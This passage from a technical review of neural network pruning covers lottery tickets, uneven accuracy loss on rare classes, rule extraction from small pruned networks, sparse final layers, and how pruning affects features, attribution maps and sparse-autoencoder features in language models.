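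The training loss shows why. The dense VGG-16 fitted wrong labels almost as closely as correct ones, and its average loss on the two differed by only 0.03 to 0.13. In the best pruned networks, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97, so they had learned much less from the wrong labels.

Temporary deletion might not be enough when some training labels are wrong. In an experiment by He and colleagues, highly pruned networks that had avoided fitting the wrong labels soon overfitted badly when the deleted weights were restored at zero and training continued at a low learning rate. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that pruning helps because the disturbance moves a network into a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. The experiment also counts against this explanation, because a low learning rate should have kept the sparse networks in such a region if they had been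 there.

He et al. suggest instead that pruning stops weights from moving far from their starting values. In their MNIST network, test accuracy was lowest when the weights had moved furthest. This relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

### Lottery tickets

If most of a trained network's weights are expendable, it might seem wasteful to train them at all. Sparse networks are usually harder to train from scratch, however. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network with random weights contains a much smaller network that can learn just as well alone, provided that it keeps its original starting weights. They call this smaller network a winning ticket, and look for one as follows:

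1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.

They usually repeated steps 2 to 4, deleting about a fifth of the remaining weights each time. Seven rounds leave 21% of the weights. At this size, a small digit classifier reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. With 13.5% of the weights, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the dense network. Three small networks for CIFAR-10 gained 3.3 to 3.5 points in accuracy at their best sparsities.

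The starting weights mattered as well as the connections. When Frankle and Carbin gave the 21% digit network new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The tickets also did better than the dense networks after the same number of steps. The surviving weights had been reset to their starting values, so only the choice of which weights to keep could carry anything over from the earlier training.

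Resetting a pruned network's remaining weights to their starting values often fails in larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried it with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The pruned network reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense one. The same connections with new random starting weights reached 73.4%, so the original starting weights gave almost no advantage.

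Researchers solved this by rewinding, or resetting the weights to their values from shortly after training began. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that ResNet-50 could keep its accuracy with 70% of its weights removed if the remaining weights were reset to their values from 4.4% of the way through training.

Frankle and colleagues explain why a short period of training helps. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders, then mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions. If the mixtures make no more errors than the copies, both copies are in the same low region of the loss. Very sparse tickets matched the dense network's accuracy only when they passed this test. The small digit network passed from the start, but larger networks passed only after some training. Rewinding therefore seems to work because early training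 roughly determines where the network will end up.

These experiments don't provide a way to skip dense training, since researchers find each ticket by training the full network at least once. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) concludes that tickets simply retrain to the same regions as the dense solution, and that nobody could have found the existing tickets without that solution.

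A ticket's connections also don't transfer directly to a network with different starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) improved such transfers significantly by first rearranging the connections to match the new network's neurons. The exact connections may matter less in some networks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that ResNet18 and VGG11 did nearly as well with randomly placed connections and new starting weights when each layer kept the same number of connections.

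*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) looks at what a ticket's starting weights might contribute. Its small models compute features with recognisable patterns of weights. In tickets, 69% of the final patterns were already complete or one change away from complete before sparse training began, compared with 55% in random sparse networks. Rewinding to the tenth pass through the data raised the tickets' share to 79%.

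Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a winning ticket inside the dense network. They called this untested, and finding tickets after training doesn't show that it's true. A winning ticket only has to be accurate and quick to train, so it may be no easier to understand than any other sparse network.

### Uneven damage

Average accuracy can hide large changes in which images a network classifies correctly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each of several sparsities on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They looked for classes whose accuracy had changed significantly relative to the overall average, and counted the test images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the dense networks'.

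| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes changed | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The significance test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity is weak evidence of uneven damage. The results at 70% and 90% are much stronger evidence. Some of the flagged classes improved relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

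Storing each weight less precisely did less of this kind of damage than deleting weights. The two eight-bit methods changed 119 and 144 classes, and eight-bit weights take 75% less memory than 32-bit ones. Deleting 70% of the weights changed 372 classes and saves slightly less memory, even before counting the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights.

The affected images were already difficult for dense networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample. The participants judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from bad labels.

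But pruning also affects unusual examples that are correctly labelled. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that, in a collection of celebrity photographs, rare attributes were over-represented among the images whose classification changed after pruning. Hooker and colleagues also found that pruning made networks more fragile. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on images with one type of speckled noise was 40% lower, in relative terms, than the dense network's.

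Rare classes can matter most, as in medicine. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images, while the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods, performance generally fell sooner and further on rarer conditions. They suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common condition but fewer for a rare one, so pruning harms recognition of the rare one more. Two of the methods included training after pruning and two didn't, so the study is better evidence about rarity than about which method is best.

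Sometimes the damage comes from the way a network is pruned. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, mostly attacks. Deleting 80% of the weights in every layer lowered its accuracy by 16 points but halved its macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally, from 0.542 to 0.271. The first layer had only 192 weights, three for each of its 64 filters. Pruning left 38 of them, and almost half the filters had no input. When Biswas pruned every layer except this one, which held less than 1% of the network's weights, macro-F1 fell by only 0.013. This doesn't explain the ImageNet results, because the standard version of Hooker and colleagues' method already leaves the first layer unpruned.

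### When pruning helps

Pruning is most likely to improve generalisation when many training labels are wrong and sparsity is high, usually above 90% in He and colleagues' experiments. Early stopping provides some of the same benefit. When He and colleagues took each network's best test accuracy from any point in training, the dip in accuracy at intermediate sparsity almost disappeared. The best accuracy still generally rose with pruning until sparsity became quite high, so early stopping didn't make pruning redundant. Jin and colleagues also cite a study by Giles and Omlin in which pruning improved the generalisation of recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, more than weight decay did.

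With clean labels and moderate sparsity, a pruned image classifier is usually about as accurate as a dense one given the same amount of training, so the main reasons to prune it are to make it smaller and faster. Language models trained only once on most of their text have little overfitting for pruning to reduce, and heavy pruning makes them worse.

Too much pruning harms any network, but the training loss may not show it. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks that lose some of their weights before training. Deleting more weights improved the theoretical guarantee on test error, up to a threshold. The paper also proves that a heavily pruned network can drive its training loss towards zero by memorising noise, while doing no better than guessing on new data. A sparse network with a low training loss may therefore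 contain no general rule to interpret.

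## Reading rules and decisions from small sparse networks

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky hoped to trim networks down to a few rules, even at some loss of accuracy. They wrote that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right. In the 1990s, researchers extracted rules from pruned networks, but the networks were small and the problems suited the method.

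### Trimming a network down to a rule

Mozer and Smolensky delete the units whose removal would raise the training error least. Like Le Cun and colleagues, they estimate this rise, which they call relevance, instead of measuring it for each unit in turn. They multiply the output of unit i by a number αᵢ, where 1 leaves the unit as it is and 0 removes it. The slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 then gives an estimate of the relevance:

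ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

Backpropagation computes these slopes for all units at once. But changing αᵢ has the same effect as scaling all the unit's outgoing weights, so at a minimum of the squared error, its slope with respect to αᵢ is zero, however important the unit is. Mozer and Smolensky therefore train with squared error but measure relevance with absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the outputs approach their targets.

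In one example, a network has four on/off inputs, A to D. Its output should be on when A and B are both on, and also when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, one learns the rule about A and B, and the other learns the exception. Over 100 runs, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Measuring relevance with squared error ranked them in the wrong order, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Deleting the exception unit would leave a network with a simple description ("on if A and B are on") that is right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. How well that describes the original network depends on how much the remaining case, with all inputs off, matters.

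Another example shows that trimming can create a rule instead of uncovering one. A network learned to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, using seven features of each train. It relied on nearly all of them, because six were partly correlated with the answer. But two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, each of 100 runs kept one of these pairs. Random deletion would have done so 9.5% of the time. Each trimmed network follows a simple rule, but the original network didn't use either pair alone.

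### The MONK's problems

Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on the MONK's problems, whose rules are known, so it is possible to check what a pruned network has learned. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes 432 imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot is smiling, what it is holding, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. A learning program trains on between 122 and 169 robots and has to classify all 432. In the third problem, about 5% of the training labels are wrong. The table gives Hassibi and Stork's results.

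| Problem | A robot belongs to the class if | Weights before pruning | Weights after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its head and body have the same shape, or its jacket is red | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| 2 | exactly two of its attributes have their first listed value | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't an octagon | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

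Hassibi and Stork argued that these networks were now simple enough for existing methods to recover the rules behind the data. They didn't carry out the extraction, but small networks built by hand show what it would involve. Four weights are enough for the second half of the rule in problem 3, with inputs that are 1 when true and 0 when false:

h = ReLU(1 − blue − octagon)

y = h

The four weights are the bias, the two input weights and the weight from h to the output. The output is 1 only if the jacket isn't blue and the body isn't an octagon. This rule misclassifies only the 12 robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, so its accuracy is 420/432, or 97.2%. The network that Optimal Brain Surgeon left with four weights had the same score and probably computes the same half-rule. The unpruned network also had this score, so the other half may have been missing before pruning.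 A person reading the four weights would get a clear but incomplete rule, while several of the rule-learning programs in Thrun and colleagues' comparison classified all 432 robots correctly.

Problem 1 is harder to read. Let H be the head's score, which is 1 for round, 0 for square and −1 for an octagon, and let B be the same score for the body. This network follows the rule, placing a robot in the class when y is positive:

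h₁ = ReLU(H − B)

h₂ = ReLU(B − H)

h₃ = ReLU(red)

y = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

The network has 13 nonzero weights, one fewer than Optimal Brain Surgeon left. The unit h₃ represents "red jacket", but no single unit represents "same shape". For example, h₁ is on when the head is round and the body is square, and h₂ is on when the head is square and the body is round. The shapes match only when both units are off, so a reader has to consider them together. The inputs for "square" have no connections, but the network can still detect a square because a shape that is neither round nor octagonal must be square.

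### From a pruned network to if-then rules

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) worked out a full procedure for turning a pruned network into rules. Their main example uses 1,000 artificial customer records with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission and make of car. A customer belongs to Group A if they are under 40 and earn $50,000–100,000, between 40 and 59 and earn $75,000–125,000, or at least 60 and earn $25,000–75,000. Everyone else is in Group B. Lu and colleagues turned the attributes into 86 on/off inputs, such as "salary at least $100,000", and gave the network four hidden units.

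The first step is to train the network with a penalty that combines weight elimination with ordinary weight decay, which keeps the useful weights from growing too large. Setiono (1997) used such a penalty in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* on the MONK's problems and others. Many of his pruned networks had fewer connections than any in earlier papers.

The second step is pruning. Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit, and v the weight from that hidden unit to an output. Deleting w changes the hidden unit's weighted sum by at most |w|, because the input is 0 or 1. The hidden unit's tanh has a slope of at most 1 and the output unit's sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4. If the output for a record was within 0.3 of its target and |vw| is at most 0.6, the error after deletion is at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45.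 This is below 0.5, so the network still classifies the record correctly.

That guarantee covers only one deletion, so Lu and colleagues retrain the network after each round and check its accuracy. If no weight passes the test, they delete the one with the smallest product anyway. They stop when accuracy on the training data would fall below 90%. In the example, this left three hidden units and 17 weights. They report starting with 386 weights, but the layer sizes they give imply 356.

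Even 17 weights don't translate directly into rules, because a hidden unit's activation can be anywhere between −1 and 1. In the third step, Lu and colleagues group similar activations and replace each one with its group's average. If this lowers the accuracy too much, they use narrower groups. The three hidden units in this network needed only three, two and three values, which makes 18 combinations. Three short rules cover the five combinations that lead to Group A.

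The fourth step is to express the hidden values in terms of the inputs. The second hidden unit has only two inputs left, "salary at least $100,000" and "age at least 40". Its value is 1 if either is true and 0 if neither is, so it computes a logical OR. After working out the other two units in the same way, Lu and colleagues substituted the results into the three rules and dropped one combination that no customer could meet. Four rules for Group A remained:

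- under 40, with a salary below $100,000 and no commission
- under 40, with a salary of $50,000–100,000
- between 40 and 59, with a salary below $125,000 and no commission
- at least 60, with a salary of at least $25,000 and some commission

Commission isn't part of the original definition, but in these artificial records, customers who earn $75,000 or more receive no commission and everyone else receives some. The network had learned to use commission as a sign of salary, and when commission is read that way, the four rules match the definition exactly. This reliance on commission is useful to know about, because the network would make mistakes if higher earners began to receive commission. C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from a decision tree, produced 18 rules from the same data. The tree's test accuracy was 96%, compared with 100% for the pruned network.

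A fifth step is necessary when a hidden unit still has too many inputs. Seven on/off inputs, for example, can form 128 patterns, too many to turn into a short rule by listing them. Lu and colleagues then train a new small network to predict the unit's grouped values from the same inputs, prune it and extract rules from it, repeating this if necessary. They needed this step for a genetics problem with 60 attributes. The new network is trained only to match the unit's grouped values, so its rules may not describe how the unit's own weights produce them.

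The procedure also recovered the exact definitions in two other artificial problems. On five harder problems, the pruned networks had test accuracies of 90.9–93.1%, and C4.5 was slightly more accurate on four of the five. In one of these problems, the definition of Group A depended on age, education and salary. NeuroRule found five rules that used only these attributes, while C4.5rules found ten, one of which referred to the make of the customer's car. On 10,000 new records, two of NeuroRule's rules were always right when they assigned a customer to Group A. The other three were right 78%, 89% and 92% of the time.

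Rule extraction has also had some success with real data. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, applied the method to problems in molecular biology and signal processing and reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* likewise reported that NeuroRule's rules were concise and accurate on three sets of real credit data. In Setiono and Liu's *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, the extracted rules were similar to those from decision trees in accuracy, number and length. This shows that people can read such networks about as easily as decision trees, but it also raises the question of why someone who wants rules shouldn't simply use a tree.

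### Rules about the data and rules about the network

One reason to extract rules from a network is that it may already be in use, and people want to know how it makes decisions. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separates this purpose from using a network to discover rules about the data. The two purposes can conflict when the network makes mistakes. If a lender's network wrongly rejects some applicants, rules that accept them are more accurate but less faithful to the network. Those rules would be better for predicting who will repay a loan, but a regulator investigating the rejections would need rules that reproduce them.

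NeuroRule's rules describe the pruned network, which differs slightly from the one that training produced. Lu and colleagues mention that their networks were more accurate before pruning, so the two versions must disagree about some customers. This doesn't matter if the pruned network replaces the original, but people who keep using the original need to check how often the rules match its answers.

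Pruning is also not needed to describe a network's decisions briefly. Craven and Shavlik introduced Trepan in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It feeds inputs to a trained network and builds a decision tree from the outputs. In the credit comparison, Trepan's trees were also concise and accurate. But Trepan treats the network as a black box, so its trees can only describe which outputs the network gives. Pruning makes it possible to describe how the network reaches an output by following a rule through the hidden units, as with the OR of salary and age.

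### When a sparse network has short rules

The customer network was readable partly because its inputs already had meanings, so a condition like "age at least 40" is easy to understand. If the inputs were the pixels of a photograph, a rule of the same length might describe the brightness of five scattered pixels, which would explain very little.

It also had only one hidden layer, so Lu and colleagues had to substitute one set of rules into another just once. Suppose a deeper network needs two rules to describe each unit, with three conditions per rule, and each condition concerns a different unit in the layer below. Describing a unit in terms of the inputs then takes two rules in the first layer, but can take 2 × 2³ = 16 in the second and 2 × 16³ = 8,192 in the third. Some of these rules will be redundant or impossible, but the list still becomes too long to read after a few layers.

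Finally, the definition of Group A was short to begin with. In the second MONK's problem, by contrast, the rule "exactly two attributes have their first value" is short only if counting is allowed. Expressing it as if-then rules about individual attributes takes 15 rules, one for each pair of attributes, with six conditions in each. ID3, a standard decision tree program, classified only 67.9% of the robots correctly. A program called AQ17-DCI classified them all correctly after it created a new attribute that counted how many attributes had their first value. Counting is easy for a neural network because a unit already adds up its inputs, which helps explain how 15 weights could solve the problem.

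The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. Deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are on takes 512 if-then rules with ten conditions each, while a network of about 120 weights can do it by extending the XOR network to ten inputs. A person might still understand that network by noticing that all its hidden units count the inputs. So a sparse network may have no short list of if-then rules and still be understandable. To understand it, the reader has to find the right concepts, such as counting, which pruning doesn't supply.

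### A sparse last layer on a deep network

Deep networks for images and text fail most of these conditions, but their last layer is simpler. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only this layer sparse. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the dense version of this layer has about two million weights, connecting 2,048 features to 1,000 classes.

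Wong and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained a new last layer with a mixture of the absolute-value and squared penalties. They tried penalties of different strengths and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, the chosen layer used 20 to 30 features per class. The table gives the accuracy of the dense and sparse layers with all their features and with only those that have the largest weights (ten for images and five for text).

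| Task | Dense | Sparse | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten types of scene | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic or acceptable comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time in the two text tasks, so the dense layers' five strongest features were nearly useless on their own. Looking only at a dense layer's largest weights would therefore give a misleading picture of how it works. In a sparse layer, the five strongest features account for almost all of the accuracy. The scene classifier was an exception. Its dense layer did just as well with ten features, and making it sparse lowered its accuracy by six percentage points.

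Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparsity helped people to predict a network's behaviour. They showed online workers five features that an image classifier used to recognise an unnamed class. For each feature, the workers saw its weight and an artificial picture designed to activate it strongly. They then chose which of three photographs the network would consider most likely to belong to the class. Up to five workers answered each of about 1,000 questions for each layer, and the researchers combined their votes. The combined answers were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the right photograph belonged to a different class, so that the workers had to predict a mistake by the network, they still scored 57.3% with the sparse layer.

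This is direct evidence that sparsity can help people, which the work on rule extraction mostly lacks. But the task was fairly easy, because Wong and colleagues chose photographs to which the network gave quite different scores. The workers also saw only five features from each layer, which was a fair sample of the roughly 39 that the sparse layer used per class but a tiny part of the 2,048 that the dense layer used. So some of the gap comes from how much of each layer they saw. That is an advantage of sparsity, since looking through 2,048 pictures is impractical, but it doesn't make the individual features clearer.

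The sparse layers also helped find faults. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes. Wong and colleagues showed workers some of these misclassified photographs together with the strongest feature for the wrong answer. The workers thought the feature matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature, so they could often see what had misled the network.

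In another test, Wong and colleagues examined a toxic-comment detector whose developers had trained it not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated such words as strong evidence that a comment was acceptable. When they added "christianity" to toxic comments, the sparse version accepted 74% of them, and the original model, with its dense layer, accepted 62%. Reading the sparse layer therefore revealed a fault in the dense model too, but they had to test the dense model separately to confirm it.

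None of these explanations shows how the network computes its features. The sparse layer recognises a quill pen partly by a feature for feathery textures and another for glass bottles in the background, but those features are computed by more than 20 million weights in the earlier layers, which are unchanged. Features are named from the pictures or words that activate them strongly, so a name can be misleading if the feature also responds to something unrelated. For the test in which workers predicted the network's choices, Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, because its features tend to look more familiar to people. They note that pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to make sense of.

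## Neurons, features and attribution maps after pruning

Wong and colleagues made the last layer of an image classifier easier to follow but left the features that feed into it unchanged. Pruning the rest of the network could make those features clearer or blur them together. Frankle and Bau considered both possibilities in 2019, but their experiment supported their third hypothesis, that pruning makes no difference until the network loses accuracy.

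### Neurons that match a concept

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, which compares the places in a photograph that activate a unit with labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method marks the pixels where a unit's activation is in the top 0.5% of all its activations. For each concept, it divides the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with that concept by the number that are marked, labelled or both. A unit counts as interpretable if the result is above 0.05 for at least one concept.

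In one study, researchers pruned ResNet-50 in steps, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each time and resetting the others to their values from early in training. They examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers. In all three networks they trained, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same and accuracy matched the dense network's until only 16.8% of the weights remained. Both declined with further pruning. Units for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts such as colours.

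With 89% of the weights deleted, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or a little over half of all the originally interpretable units, matched the same concept as before, even though the network had retrained almost from the beginning.

The test is lenient, however. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels and another 1,000 are labelled "dog". The unit passes if the two sets share just 96 pixels, so over 90% of its strongest activations could be on something else. A unit that responds to dogs, wheels and text could count as a dog unit, and the count would stay the same if pruning removed its response to wheels. The result is therefore good evidence that moderate pruning doesn't destroy these matches, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make units respond to fewer concepts.

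Frankle and Bau deleted only scattered weights and suggested that removing whole filters might have a different effect. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, tried both kinds of pruning on GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which estimates how well someone could predict a unit's behaviour from examples. It starts with images that activate the unit strongly or weakly, then uses visual similarity to sort further images into those two groups. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, so heavier pruning didn't steadily raise or lower the score.

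But von Rad and Seuffert questioned the score. Some networks that they had pruned and not retrained still scored highly, even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They point out that if a network only distinguished colours, it would be easy to predict which images activate its units, but the network would classify almost at random.

The output units also had surprisingly low scores. Each stands for one class, so the images that activate the goldfish unit, for example, should mostly show goldfish and be easy to recognise. In the three pruned networks that von Rad and Seuffert checked, the units for well-recognised classes scored no higher than the others. The score may therefore be a poor measure of interpretability, which could explain why it showed no relationship with pruning.

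### Attribution maps at light and heavy sparsity

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) studied how pruning affects attribution maps. They trained ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs and pruned it in rounds to as much as 70% sparsity. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them.

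Suwal and colleagues tested two kinds of map. A plain gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients over a series of images running from a blank image to the real one. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on a few pixels. They also removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how far accuracy fell, since a larger fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels. The table shows the sparsity at which each measure was best.

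| Measure | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on a few pixels | about 10% | about 20% |
| Fall in accuracy when the top pixels are removed | about 20% | 50–70% |

On the pixel-removal test, one method's maps thus did better with light pruning and the other's with heavy pruning. Both kinds of map looked sharper at 10–30% sparsity, but background noise returned at 50% and above.

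Suwal and colleagues also looked for concepts inside the network by grouping image patches from the parachute class that produced similar activations. In the dense network, the most important groups showed brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky, and light pruning largely preserved them. From 30% sparsity, the groups increasingly mixed parachutes with water and unrelated fabric. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, and some contained text. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% for the dense network to 84.0% at 70% sparsity. The result covers only one class and was judged by eye, but it suggests that a network's concepts can become less distinct while its attribution maps score better.

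In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues compared four networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how much of each attribution map fell within the object's outline, and looked for "sweet spots" where both accuracy and the map scores were better than in the dense network.

| Network | Type | Sweet spot |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 15% sparsity |
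| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 25.8% sparsity |
| Swin | Transformer | 50% sparsity, but one map score got worse |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | None |

One kind of attribution map for Swin also improved at 87.5–98.5% sparsity, which Cassano and colleagues treat as a special case. They conclude that pruning generally makes networks less interpretable, but the map scores for their two ResNets mostly held steady or rose even as accuracy fell.

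Object outlines are an imperfect standard for attribution maps, because they mark the part of the image a network should use, which may differ from the part it does use. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and get a low score. A higher score after pruning could mean that the network relies more on the object, which is useful, but the map may not describe the network any better.

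Tests that remove pixels have a different weakness. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that pruned vision transformers lose confidence even when pixels are removed in random order. The paper also found that finetuning a dense network changes its attribution scores about as much as pruning does. Neither Suwal's team nor Cassano's compared its pruned networks with a dense one retrained in the same way. Cassano and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, so even their lightly pruned networks had trained for at least twice as long as the dense ones. Jin and colleagues found that longer training could explain similar gains in accuracy, and it might explain some of these gains too.

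A network at 15% sparsity still has 85% of its weights, so if its attribution maps are clearer, it is not because a person has far fewer connections to trace.

### Pruning a copy for each input

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, use pruning to explain one decision at a time. The network in use stays dense, and their method prunes a temporary copy of it for each image:

1. Make altered versions of the image by cropping it, masking parts of it and changing its colours.
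2. Run these versions through the dense network and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
3. Prune each layer of the copy while keeping its outputs for these images as close as possible to the originals.
4. Apply an ordinary explanation method to the pruned copy.

SPADE's third step minimises the same layer error as Optimal Brain Compression and SparseGPT, and can use either method to do it. Those methods normally use a varied calibration sample so that the pruned network keeps working in general, but SPADE calibrates on versions of a single image, so it can delete connections that matter only for other images.

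Pruning a network for a particular input could help with interpreting neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise points inside either a larger or a smaller circle. When they searched for the input that most activated the output neuron, they always landed near the centre of the larger circle, which hid the neuron's response to the smaller one. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the search found that circle instead.

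They found something similar in an ImageNet classifier that had misclassified photographs of a matchstick and a spotlight as lighters. An artificial picture designed to activate the lighter neuron did not help explain the mistakes. After they pruned the network separately for each photograph, the artificial pictures showed a match head in one case and a flame in the other.

To test attribution maps without relying on object outlines, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to give particular wrong answers whenever a photograph contained certain emoji. A good map should highlight the emoji. They scored each map by the chance that it ranked a random emoji pixel above a random pixel elsewhere. SPADE raised the average score across ten attribution methods from 91.0% to 96.6%. Replacing the last layer with a sparse one, as Wong and colleagues had done, raised it only to 91.5%. The comparison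 somewhat favours SPADE, because Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose how heavily to prune each layer by maximising scores on images with planted emoji.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on ordinary photographs. This test used a faster version of SPADE and added pixels to a blank image in the order given by each map. With a good map, the dense network should quickly become confident in its original answer. The average score rose from 44.2% to 47.2%, and eight of the ten methods improved. But the score for LIME, which was the highest without pruning, fell from 73.2% to 65.4%.

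Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also ran a study with 24 volunteers, who completed 746 tasks. Each task used a misclassified photograph with two regions marked, one linked to the correct class and the other to the network's wrong answer. The volunteers saw an artificial picture for one of the two class neurons and had to choose the region that activated that neuron. They chose correctly 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. About half the difference came from volunteers being less likely to say they couldn't decide with SPADE. The "correct" regions came from another attribution method applied to the dense network, so they may sometimes have been wrong.

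These results support a narrower claim than the one Frankle and Bau tested. SPADE can make an existing explanation method more useful for a single image, but it doesn't produce a pruned network that is clearer across all images. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't trace circuits or find all the concepts that activate a neuron. They consider it unproven that SPADE works by separating a neuron's different meanings. SPADE took more than 16 minutes per image with the more exact pruning method and 23 seconds with the faster version, or about three seconds per image when it processed images in groups.

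### Which features survive in a language model

For language models, researchers have mostly studied the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three models with 1 to 2 billion weights without retraining them. They trained one SAE on each dense model and another on each pruned version. A feature from the dense model counted as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned version were each other's closest match and pointed in similar directions in activation space, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

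Rare features survived much more often than frequent ones. The table compares the 20% of features that were active least often with the 20% that were active most often.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity, dense and pruned | Rarest features surviving | Most frequent features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 and 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 and 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
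| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 and 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 and 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 and 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Pruning badly damaged several of these models. A perplexity of 34,020 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34,020 equally likely next tokens. The Llama model at 30% sparsity shows the same pattern, and it gives the best evidence because it still worked almost as well as the dense model.

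Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently beat magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. Their own perplexities for Gemma 3 contradict this:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 |
| 30% | 333 | 822 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| 50% | over 1 million | 34,020 |

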